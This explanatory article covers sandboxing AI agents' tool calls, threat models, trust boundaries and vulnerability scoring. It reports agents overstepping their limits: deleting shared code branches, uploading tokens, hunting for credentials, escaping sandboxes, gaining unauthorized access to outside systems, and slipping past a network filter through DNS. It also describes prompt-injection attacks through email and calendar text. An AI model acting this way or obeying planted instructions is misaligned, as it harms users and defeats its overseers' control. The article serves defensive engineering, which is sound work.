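# Isolating the tool calls of AI agents in processes, containers and micro-VMs, and how the trust boundary sets the threat model

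## What a tool call is and where it runs

Tool-call isolation confines the code that an AI agent runs, so that the code can reach only part of the computer and network around it. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The model only produces text. To edit a file or test a program, it depends on the agent loop (also called the harness), an ordinary program that sends text to the model and carries out the actions requested in its replies. Each request is a tool call. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex issue tool calls on their users' own machines, and many of those calls run commands that could also delete files, read passwords or send data to strangers.

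### From text to a running process

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test is failing. The model replies with a short structured passage that names a tool, here a command shell, and gives a command to run, such as `pytest`, a common program for running Python tests. Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The agent loop extracts the command from the passage and applies whatever checks its maker or user has set up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described Claude Code's default as asking the user for approval before every file write and shell command. If the command passes the checks, the agent loop starts it through the operating system. `pytest` runs, prints a few lines about the failure and exits. The agent loop adds those lines to the session text and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step.

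The operating system started a process, which is a running program that has its own memory and acts under a user account. A process can compute freely within its own memory, but it needs the kernel to access the disk or the network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. When `pytest` opens a file, it makes a system call. The kernel then checks the process's account against the file's permissions and either opens the file or denies access.

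A new process normally takes on the account of the process that launched it, so `pytest` runs under the same account as the agent loop, and the agent loop runs under the developer's. The kernel's check doesn't distinguish a command that the developer typed from one that a model wrote, so by default the model's command has all the developer's rights. It can read private documents and saved login keys, change or delete any file the developer could, connect to any server and start other programs.

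Those further programs inherit the same rights, which matters because commands usually start other programs. A package manager, which downloads and installs other people's code, may run installation scripts that neither the developer nor the model has read. Restrictions are inherited in the same way. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox* (the general term for a restricted environment for code), the limits in Codex cover commands such as `git`, package managers and test runners as well as the agent's built-in file operations. If they covered only the built-in file operations, shell commands would be unrestricted.

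Some tool calls go to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. That server may run on somebody else's computer, so a tool call doesn't always start a process on the user's machine. The server's output still enters the model's input like any other tool output.

### Three places to run the code

The host is the machine and operating system that the isolation is meant to protect. Agent builders have three broad choices for where the code runs relative to the host.

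In the process-local tier, tools run as ordinary processes on the host, either with the user's full rights or under extra rules that the host's kernel enforces. Claude Code and Codex both support such rules, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read files, but they can write only inside the workspace (the folder the agent may work in) and have no network access unless someone grants it.

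In the container tier, the code has its own files and list of processes, but it still relies on the host's kernel or on a substitute kernel in front of it. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs model-written code this way on the company's servers. It uses a substitute kernel called gVisor and keeps the files only for the session.

In the micro-VM tier, the code runs in a small virtual machine, which is a computer that software imitates inside a real one with help from the processor. The operating system and programs inside the virtual machine are called the guest. The guest has its own kernel, so a system call from `pytest` goes to that kernel instead of the host's. A host program called the virtual machine monitor creates the virtual machine and emulates its devices. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, relies on the same kind of separation, though Anthropic describes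 its machine as a full virtual machine.

| Tier | What separates the code from the host | Kernel that answers the code's system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Process, no added restrictions | Only the limits on the user's own account | The host's |
| Process, with restrictions | Rules that the host's kernel applies to the process | The host's |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The host's, or a substitute in front of it |
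| Micro-VM | Hardware virtualization and the virtual machine monitor | The guest's own |

None of this machinery is specific to AI. Anthropic writes that agents still "read files, open sockets, and spawn processes" (a socket is one end of a network connection), and engineers began restricting those operations long before agents existed.

### Where the harm comes from

A command that runs with a person's full rights can do damage for different reasons. Anthropic's May 2026 post distinguishes three sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

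User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A user may tell the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they don't understand. Asking the same user for approval does not protect against this misuse.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for, and most recorded cases are mundane. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from Anthropic's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. The company distinguishes it from honest mistakes, such as mistaking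 a shared resource for a private one, and from a model pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

Better models make fewer plain errors, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction, so they do not simply shrink this category. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during security tests.

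External attackers reach an agent through tools, files or the network. Some attack the software around the model by conventional means. Others use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The victim may never notice, because users tend to look only at an agent's final reply, as Dziemian and colleagues (2026) point out in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, and an attack can leave no trace there.

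Isolation is attractive because it works the same way regardless of who or what prompted a command. If a credential isn't present where the code runs, no command there can leak it.

### Why approvals and model training leave a gap

The alternative is to have a person check each action. According to Anthropic's May 2026 post, users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless and should be approved, so neither number proves that users are careless.

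The August post also reports an experiment, which is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A developer guarding a live database would probably do better, since the testers were working in a test environment with nothing at stake and Anthropic was arguing against manual approval as the default. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session. Many users also skip the review entirely, as a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

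Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip this review. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's own justifications and text planted in a tool's output cannot sway its decision. When Anthropic first tested the whole pipeline, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real overeager ones. The 17% represents about nine misses out of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

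Later results are mixed. In the August experiment the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic hardened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), the first independent evaluation, found a far higher miss rate on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. According to BestHub's summary of that evaluation, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 115 of the 142 actions that should have been stopped went ahead, or 81%. Part of the gap comes from file edits that never reach the classifier, but the miss rate was still about 70% among the actions that did reach it. The miss rate depends on how clearly users say what they want, which they often do badly, so there is no single figure to plan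 around.

Combining the two checks helps less than one might hope. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands in the August experiment, and the human testers had caught only six of those.

Training models to resist prompt injection is the other alternative, and it has made fast progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 63% over 100 attempts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. The September system card reports rates for Fable 5.1 of 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark,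 where attacks on most models from other developers succeeded 24 to 53% of the time within 15 attempts. The test sets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the downward trend is clear enough.

A rate of 0.1% is still a risk, though, because attackers can easily make many attempts. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes can expect about one success. Benchmarks that use a fixed set of attacks also make defenses look stronger than they are. When Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test and allowed it 200 tries at each, 56.87% of the tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Probes that scan tool output for planted instructions cut this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The Anthropic card calls this test highly permissive, which is fair because real attackers rarely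 get to practice on the exact target. The card also attributes every success in the run without probes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter flags a request. This is somewhat reassuring about the newer model but not very reassuring about the product, since users get the same fallback.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 injection attempts against newer Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. It had optimized those attacks against Opus 4.7, however, so it was not adapting them to the models under test.

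Limits on what code can reach have drawbacks. Each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that need the network or the host are harder to run. But the limits reduce reliance on other defences. Permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added its process-level sandbox to Claude Code. The limits also cover cases that approvals and training can miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the colleague ran it. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, filters that check for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Only a boundary that kept the file out of reach or blocked the outgoing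 connection would have stopped the leak.

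## Stating the trust boundary and which attacks are in scope

Whether the credential leak in Anthropic's February exercise counts as a failure of the isolation depends on what its designers promised. The leak is a flaw they should fix if they promised that no command could read the credentials file. If they promised only to stop instructions from outside the user's own messages, the system worked as described, even though the credentials leaked.

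A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and which attacks its designers claim it stops. Those attacks are in scope, and if one succeeds, the system has a flaw. The threat model depends on a trust boundary, the line between the parts of the system the designers trust and the parts they don't. Some mechanism has to enforce rules at that line.

### Writing the threat model

Suppose the developer whose agent ran `pytest` now has the agent run it in a micro-VM on their laptop. The first step is to list the assets, which are the things worth protecting. These include saved login keys, files outside the workspace and the laptop's access to the company's internal servers. The developer may also want the source code in the workspace to stay secret and free of tampering. Secrecy and integrity should be listed separately, because a mechanism that protects one may not protect the other.

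Next the developer names the attacker and writes down what the attacker controls. Anyone who can publish a package that the agent installs or edit a web page that it reads has some influence over its commands. Text can lead the model to issue any command, and a package's installation script can run commands without going through the model. The safest assumption is therefore that the attacker controls everything inside the virtual machine. This assumption also covers careless users and models that go beyond their instructions. It means the developer can't rely on any information the virtual machine provides about itself, including its logs.

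The third step is to name the trusted parts. On the laptop these are the processor, the host's kernel, the virtual machine monitor, any program that filters network traffic, and the person who approves exceptions. The promises no longer hold if a trusted part fails, so a short list is better. For example, coproduct-opensource's *Threat Model (25k plan)* assumes that Firecracker, a small virtual machine monitor, isolates the guest from the host's kernel. A bug in Firecracker could therefore defeat the system without contradicting the threat model, so anyone who relies on the system should also follow Firecracker's security notices. An adversary need not be hostile, and the same document counts accidental misconfiguration by an operator among its adversaries.

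Then the developer draws the trust boundary, in this case between the guest and the host. A boundary exists only where a mechanism enforces it. Instructing the agent to stay inside the project folder doesn't create one, because a command that accesses files outside the folder will still run.

The fifth step is to list everything that crosses the trust boundary in each direction. The workspace and server replies go in, and edited files, network requests and the text that the model will read next come out. Anything missing from the list can leave a path unguarded. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. OpenAI's network filter did not cover that path.

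Finally, the developer sorts the attacks into three groups. Hostile code that tries to read the login keys is in scope. An attacker who already controls the laptop's kernel is out of scope, so the isolation isn't meant to handle that case and some other control has to. The third group is accepted attacks, which the developer knows can succeed but has decided not to prevent. If the tests need a public package registry, for example, hostile code might smuggle source code out in its requests to that registry. The developer may accept this risk for an open-source project but not for a bank's payment system. It helps to record who accepted the risk and why, because the reason may stop being true.

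An in-scope promise should be specific enough to test. "Code in the guest cannot read files outside the workspace" is a better promise than "the sandbox is secure" because an engineer can try to read such a file from the guest.

### Classing a tool by its authority

Setting the trust boundary requires placing each tool on one side of it. Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for software that hosts agents, bases that decision on who chooses the inputs that matter and how tightly the operation limits its own effects, which is a better guide than the tool's name.

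Suppose three products each give the model a tool called `fetch`. In the first, the tool contacts a single provider at an address the developers fixed. The model can trigger the request but can't redirect it, so Grida would let the tool run on the host as a trusted service. In the second, the model supplies an address, and the tool checks it and every redirect against pre-approved destinations. Grida calls this a structured capability and also allows it to run on the host. In the third, the tool sends a request to any address the model supplies. Grida classes this tool with shell commands and requires it to run under confinement.

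An unrestricted fetch is dangerous because the request comes from the host, so it can reach internal servers that an outside attacker could not contact directly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, records such a weakness in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for AI agents that act by writing Python code. According to Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, the library does not filter outgoing requests from web modules that a developer has authorised. NCC Group, a security consultancy, advises developers to leave such general modules switched off and to write specific tools with built-in constraints for each service the agent needs.

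The rule also applies when a trusted build service on the host executes a file that the agent edited. The agent has then in effect run code on the host, even if its file editor can write only inside the workspace, so Grida requires confinement for that later run too. Grida also warns that labelling two tools in the same process with separate permissions does not isolate them, because they share the process's memory and credentials.

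The structured capability is the weak point because it is only as secure as its checks. A bug in the code that compares addresses could make the second `fetch` behave like the third. Grida addresses this with an optional layer of operating-system restrictions around the trusted host software, which seems sensible for any product with more than a few such tools.

### Two published statements

Docker's *Security model*, which covers the company's sandboxes for running agents locally, is a useful example of a short statement. The micro-VM is the primary trust boundary, and the agent has full control inside it, including `sudo` (administrator rights). This makes the rest of the statement much simpler, because Docker doesn't have to promise anything about the agent's behaviour inside the VM, even that it won't damage the VM's system files. The document then lists separately what crosses into the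 VM and what crosses back to the host.

Docker also documents how a user can change the trust boundary. Sandboxes can share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. If one sandbox can write to the store, Docker treats all the sandboxes that use it as inside the same trust boundary. Local MCP servers run outside the virtual machine with the host's permissions, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted. An attack through such a server can damage the host without breaching the boundary Docker promised to defend.

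Docker leaves the attacker implicit. Ghosh names one. Tracekit Box, released as open source in October 2026, runs each agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine with no network card, and Ghosh assumes that the agent is hostile, either through prompt injection or because it follows instructions in a file it has read. There are three trust domains:

- The host is trusted. It holds the user's files, the real credentials and the program that filters network traffic.
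- The guest is untrusted. This includes the helper program that Tracekit Box itself installs there to receive commands.
- The signer is trusted and out of the agent's reach. It is a program that approves or refuses actions at the boundary and signs a record of each decision.

Because the threat model assumes the attacker controls the whole guest, the host can't trust even its own helper program there. The host therefore limits the size of every message from the helper and checks its format and any file paths in it.

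Ghosh then pairs each of the attacker's goals with the mechanism that should defeat it. To prevent credential theft, the guest holds only a placeholder, and the host substitutes the real value in outgoing requests to the approved service. To prevent unnoticed changes to the user's code, the host applies a patch only after the signer has allowed each file in it.

The resulting guarantees are narrow. The signer approves or rejects every command that the host starts in the guest, but Ghosh states that this doesn't cover further programs which that command starts. The system also approves or rejects every outbound connection before making it, either by checking an allow-list or by asking a person. But it doesn't check what the agent sends to an approved destination, and some destinations fetch material for whoever calls them, so they could pass workspace data further on. In the terms used above,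 Ghosh has accepted that attack.

In practice, some components are less separated than the design intends. The signer runs on the same machine as the rest of the host software, and every record in the paper comes from a development setup in which both use the same account. The agent still can't forge a record there, but another process running under that account could. Ghosh also runs Firecracker without its jailer, a companion program that restricts the virtual machine monitor in case an attacker takes it over. All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed on real hardware virtualization, and automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which Ghosh fixed. These results support the claim that the mechanisms work as described, but they come from the system's own developer, and there is no documented attempt by an outsider to attack it yet.

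A page like Docker's, with an added sentence describing the attacker and a list of exclusions, would serve most teams well. They don't need anything as long as Ghosh's paper.

### One flaw with three scores

The smolagents library shows what happens when nobody is sure where the trust boundary lies. By default, it runs the model's code in a local Python executor, an interpreter that restricts which modules and functions the code can use. In 2025, a researcher found that the executor did not restrict the permitted modules tightly enough, so hostile code could escape and run anything on the host. The maintainers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-5120, in version 1.17.0.

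Three entries describe the flaw in almost identical words but give it different severity scores. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists 7.6 out of 10, a score from the bug-bounty platform huntr. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), from the Python community's advisory database, lists 9.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0.

The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit organisation FIRST maintains. An analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula converts this set of values, called a vector, into a number. The vectors behind 7.6 and 9.9 have the same values for six metrics: the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, requires no prior privileges, and causes a low loss of confidentiality, a high loss of integrity and a low loss of availability. They differ on user interaction,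 which is "required" for 7.6 and "none" for 9.9, and on scope, which is "unchanged" for 7.6 and "changed" for 9.9.

User interaction means that someone other than the attacker must do something for the attack to work. Scope is the metric that matters for isolation. FIRST says scope changes when the damage "breaches a security/trust boundary" and reaches something that a different authority controls, and it gives a sandbox as an example of an authority. If the executor is a sandbox, an escape changes scope because it reaches files that the operating system governs. Scope stays the same if the executor is only a convenience, since the code and the files were already under the authority of the user's account.

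Version 3.1 of the formula works as follows, where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                       (scope unchanged)
               = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15    (scope changed)

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

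Score          = round up [ Impact + Exploitability ]             (scope unchanged)
               = round up [ 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) ]    (scope changed)
```

The formula caps the score at 10, sets it to 0 when the impact is zero or less, and rounds up to one decimal place. The 7.6 vector is labeled with the older version 3.0, but NVD's *CVSS v3 Equations* gives the same base formula for that version, so the two are comparable.

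FIRST assigns 0.22 to a low loss and 0.56 to a high one, so ISS for this flaw is 1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.7323. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 times the value for user interaction, which is 0.85 for "none" and 0.62 for "required". Only two of the four combinations appear in the records, but calculating all four shows the effect of each metric separately.

| User interaction | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Before rounding | Score |
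|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changed | 5.269 | 3.887 | 9.888 | 9.9 |
| Required | Changed | 5.269 | 2.835 | 8.752 | 8.8 |
| None | Unchanged | 4.701 | 3.887 | 8.588 | 8.6 |
| Required | Unchanged | 4.701 | 2.835 | 7.537 | 7.6 |

Changing only the judgement about scope moves the score by 1.3 or 1.2 points, depending on the user interaction setting. Changing only user interaction moves it by 1.1 or 1.0. So slightly more than half of the gap between 7.6 and 9.9 comes from disagreement over whether the escape crossed a boundary. FIRST labels scores from 9.0 up as critical, and only the first row reaches that level. Whoever assigned INCIBE's 10.0 must also have decided that scope had changed, because the highest possible score with scope unchanged is 9.8.

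The lower of the two vectors is harder to justify. Its OSV entry describes the executor as a "core security boundary" but scores the flaw as though no boundary had been crossed. That description implies a score of at least 8.8. Whether the attack requires user interaction is less clear. It does if a developer has to send an agent to read a poisoned web page, but not if a public service feeds strangers' requests to an agent.

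Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) have changed scope values for this reason. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Nozomi Networks Inc. as of 08/17/2023* (2023), they lowered one submitter's value to "unchanged" because they could not identify a boundary that the attack had crossed. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023), they corrected another flaw's value to "changed" because they could identify one. Neither flaw involves AI, and two entries are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a score can depend on whether the analyst can find a boundary in the description.

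### What a disclaimer does to the next report

Hugging Face has made contradictory statements about the trust boundary in smolagents. *Python code executors*, the reference page for version 1.25.0, describes the local executor as "suitable for running untrusted code". Elsewhere in the documentation, Hugging Face calls the executor "more secure" than ordinary Python but cautions that no solution is completely safe. In an announcement, the company told users who needed true isolation to run the code remotely, for instance in a Docker container.

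Bounty hunters also received different verdicts. On huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* page, a 2025 report of escapes from the executor in version 1.13.0 is marked "informative", which means no bounty and no CVE. A report about version 1.14.0 earned $250 and became CVE-2025-5120. The reports may have differed in quality, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but with a clear statement of scope, both researchers would have known whether their reports were in scope.

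OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) records a later escape, from September 2025, that an attacker could trigger through prompt injection. The maintainers fixed it, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), a researcher reported in March 2026 that the fix was incomplete, and the maintainers did not respond. Hugging Face then changed its description of the executor in the version 1.26.0 documentation to "It is not a security sandbox" and directed users with untrusted code to a remote executor.

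That sentence in the manual changes how any later report of the same kind should be scored. At the least, it turns scope from changed to unchanged, which would have lowered CVE-2025-5120 from 9.9 to 8.6. On a strict reading, the score would fall to zero, because FIRST tells analysts to count only the additional access that an attacker gains from a flaw. If the executor was never supposed to contain hostile code, code that escapes it gains nothing that the design withheld, so the flaw has no impact to score.

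The maintainers can now close such a report by pointing to the documentation. The fault is then treated as a deployment error, and whoever deployed the local executor with untrusted input is responsible. A researcher can still fairly argue that, because the executor restricts imports and built-in functions, those restrictions ought to work.

Vulnerability databases don't have to follow the maintainers' view of what is in scope either. Snyk lists two medium-severity flaws in the executor for version 1.26.0, neither of which has a fixed version. It also lists a high-severity flaw in how the library loads saved data, and notes that the bounty programme had rejected the report as out of scope. The disclaimer doesn't explain why the March 2026 flaw scores only 6.3, because that flaw concerns a development build of version 1.25.0, which predates the disclaimer.

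Withdrawing the claim was probably right, because researchers had broken the executor repeatedly and a false assurance is worse than none. But anyone who adopted smolagents because of the earlier wording still has the same code without that assurance, and may never reread the reference page to find out.

### Which boundaries Microsoft defends

Microsoft publishes its list of security boundaries in advance. Its servicing criteria for Windows date from 2018 and were last revised in May 2026. Under these criteria, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance if a reported flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, the flaw normally waits for a future version of Windows, and Microsoft may not address it at all.

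Microsoft names ten boundaries, including those between user accounts, between ordinary programs and the kernel, and between virtual machines. By default, anything it hasn't named is not a boundary, and the company makes no promise about it. This rule settles the question that smolagents left open.

Windows supports two kinds of container, and Microsoft treats only the Hyper-V isolated kind as a security boundary. A Hyper-V isolated container runs inside a small virtual machine, and Microsoft includes it in the virtual machine boundary. Microsoft lists ordinary Windows Server containers, which share the host's kernel, among the components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. In its container security guidance, Microsoft adds that Linux containers don't offer what it considers a robust boundary either, because they also share the host's kernel.

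Microsoft still intends to patch escapes from ordinary containers, but how it handles them depends on the rights of the process that escaped.

| Kind of Windows container | Escape by a process with administrator rights | Escape by a process without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (shares the host's kernel) | Non-security bug, for the normal repair process | Possible security flaw, which Microsoft assesses under its criteria |
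| Hyper-V isolated | Breach of a security boundary | Breach of a security boundary |

The top left cell matters for coding agents because they often need administrator rights to install packages. If a team grants those rights inside an ordinary Windows container, it loses Microsoft's commitment to treat an escape as a security problem. The team could grant the same rights in a Hyper-V isolated container and keep that commitment.

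Microsoft also names the AppContainer sandbox as a boundary, although an AppContainer is a set of restrictions on an ordinary process, not a container. Microsoft therefore makes a stronger commitment for a process-level mechanism than for server containers, the opposite of what one might expect. Someone choosing between products should check the vendor's commitment for the exact mechanism, because it can't be inferred from the tier's name.

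Microsoft classes User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, as defence in depth rather than a boundary. This means it offers extra protection with known limits, and Microsoft does not plan security updates for ways to bypass it. Coding agents' permission requests resemble this prompt. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command, which is consistent with Microsoft's classification.

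### Whom an exclusion protects

Critics object that declaring an attack out of scope protects the vendor but not the user. The vendor avoids a bounty, the cost of a repair and an embarrassing entry in a public database, while the attack works as well as before.

UAC partly supports the objection. According to Google Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, one public collection lists 81 techniques for bypassing the UAC prompt. Microsoft has fixed some of them in major updates, but others still work on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known techniques. Microsoft stated publicly and clearly for years that UAC was not a security boundary, but that didn't make the users targeted by this malware any safer.

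Microsoft's attempt to replace UAC shows how promising to defend a boundary can lead to more fixes. Microsoft designed the new feature, Administrator Protection, as a true boundary, so that flaws in it would qualify for security fixes. Google Project Zero (2026) reported nine ways around it, and Microsoft has fixed all nine, a different record from UAC's. The comparison slightly favors Administrator Protection, because Microsoft had invited the review and the feature was still in testing with a small group of volunteers, according to Petri's *Researchers Disclose Design Flaws in Windows 11 Administrator Protection*. Repairs at that stage are easier and break few people's software.

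Similar disputes have arisen over agent products. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reported that the security firm LayerX had found a way for instructions in a calendar event to make Claude run code on the user's computer. This was possible because the product let text from a low-risk source drive a high-risk tool. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model".

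The argument for stating exclusions is that every system has limits, and users who don't know them will assume generous ones. Users of smolagents had good reason to believe that the local executor could contain hostile code, because Hugging Face had told them so. With the newer wording, they can at least choose a remote executor. Similarly, a user who reads Docker's advice to trust local MCP servers can decline to register a server that doesn't deserve that trust. Exclusions also make the remaining promises more credible. Ghosh's guarantee about outbound connections is easier to believe because Ghosh concedes that the system doesn't inspect everything an approved host receives.

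The defence seems right, but it justifies only some exclusions. Users need to see the exclusion before they rely on the product, and they need a workable alternative. Microsoft handles both well for ordinary containers. It states that they are not a security boundary and, on the same page, recommends Hyper-V isolation for hostile workloads. An exclusion is much harder to defend when it covers the product's normal use. An assistant that reads calendars will read text written by strangers, because anyone can send an invitation. If its makers exclude attacks through that text, they exclude one of the main risks of using it, and a clearer notice would not fix that.

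A team isolating tool calls should treat the attacks that a vendor declares out of scope as its own remaining work. The team's own threat model should list each one, with either another control against it or the name of the person who accepted the risk.

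## Running tools as processes on the host

The simplest way to add a tool to an agent is to write it as a function inside the agent loop. When the model requests the tool, the loop calls the function without starting a new process. Claude Code's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages work this way, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. This design is quick to build, but no trust boundary separates the function from the rest of the loop.

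### Code inside the agent loop's own process

Any code running in the same process as the agent loop can read all of that process's memory, including the session text, the API key for the model provider and often login tokens for other services. It can also overwrite the functions that check permissions, and the kernel gives it the same access to files and the network as the agent loop.

Running the tool in its own thread, a separate line of execution within the process, doesn't isolate it. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the manual for a Linux sandboxing feature, describes a fix that lets threads in one process send each other signals even when they are under different restrictions, on the grounds that "threads are not security boundaries".

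A built-in file reader can still reasonably run in-process, because the agent's developers wrote its code and it does only one job. Its safety depends entirely on its own checks, such as whether a requested path is on a permitted list. Such checks are not enough for a tool that runs whatever code the model writes.

Some developers try to make running tools on the host safer with a restricted interpreter, a program that runs code but blocks part of the language, such as the module that starts shell commands. One example is the local executor in smolagents, which researchers have broken repeatedly.

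Such restrictions are hard to make safe in languages like Python, where every value is an object with links to other objects, including its type and, for a function, the module that defined it. Debuggers and test tools depend on these links. The designer of a restricted interpreter must ensure that no chain of links leads from anything permitted to anything forbidden. Allowing one more library can add thousands of objects to check, and a new version of the language can add links that nobody has considered. Many Python libraries also contain compiled code that the interpreter doesn't control, so a memory error there can bypass every rule in the language. When the restriction fails, the hostile code has all the rights of the process.

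Python's developers gave up on sandboxing code inside the interpreter. They disabled the built-in restricted mode, `rexec`, in version 2.3 because it had security holes they could not readily fix, and later removed it. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, then spent three years on a replacement called pysandbox. In 2013 he declared it broken by design and concluded that the whole interpreter should run inside an external sandbox.

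Even web browsers, which run strangers' JavaScript, don't rely on the language alone to contain it. JavaScript in a web page starts with no way to open the user's files, so browser makers add abilities one at a time instead of trying to remove them from a full language. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, still renders pages in separate processes and puts those under operating-system restrictions. A restricted interpreter can catch accidents, but it shouldn't be the only thing between hostile code and the host.

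### Handing enforcement to the kernel

The kernel is a better place to enforce access rules, because code can't open a file or a network connection without making a system call. Inspecting a command's text before running it is a much weaker check, because a harmless-looking command such as `pytest` runs whatever code the test files contain. Salaün warns that user-space programs that try to control access to kernel resources can hit race conditions with the code they monitor or misjudge how the kernel will behave.

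On macOS and Linux, the agent loop usually starts a small launcher process, which restricts itself and then runs the requested command. A process can't regain the rights it gives up this way, so neither the command nor any program it starts can remove the restrictions.

Some Linux programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's. An ordinary process must set a flag called `no_new_privs` before it can install the Linux restrictions described below. From then on, neither it nor its children can gain rights by starting such a program.

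A process inherits restrictions only from its parent. If a restricted program can send a request to a service that was already running, the service may start a new process on its behalf. That process is the service's child and has the service's rights.

### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

macOS has a mechanism that engineers call Seatbelt. A process submits a profile, which is a short program of rules that allow or deny particular actions. According to Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*, the profile covers the process and its children. A simplified profile for a coding agent might look like this:

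```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec*)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))
```

The second line blocks everything that no other rule allows. The next two let the command start programs and read any file. The last allows writing in one folder and everything beneath it. The launcher fills in the folder's location when it applies the profile. No rule allows network access, so connections fail. A working profile needs more rules, because ordinary programs also contact various system services.

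macOS checks the profile when a program asks for a resource. It does not take back files that the process already had open, so a launcher that leaves a sensitive file open passes it through the sandbox.

Chromium once had a larger version of this problem. In *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, kerrnel and rsesek explain that the browser's helper processes used to load Apple's libraries before restricting themselves. During that warm-up, the libraries acquired an unknown set of resources, which changed with every macOS release. Chromium's engineers rewrote the launch so that the profile applies before the libraries load. They accepted that an Apple update can now break part of the browser by making a library request something the profile forbids. A looser profile makes such failures less frequent but leaves more resources available to an attacker.

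Apple publishes no documentation for the profile language, so kerrnel and rsesek wrote their own description of it, but agent makers still use the language. Codex runs each command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

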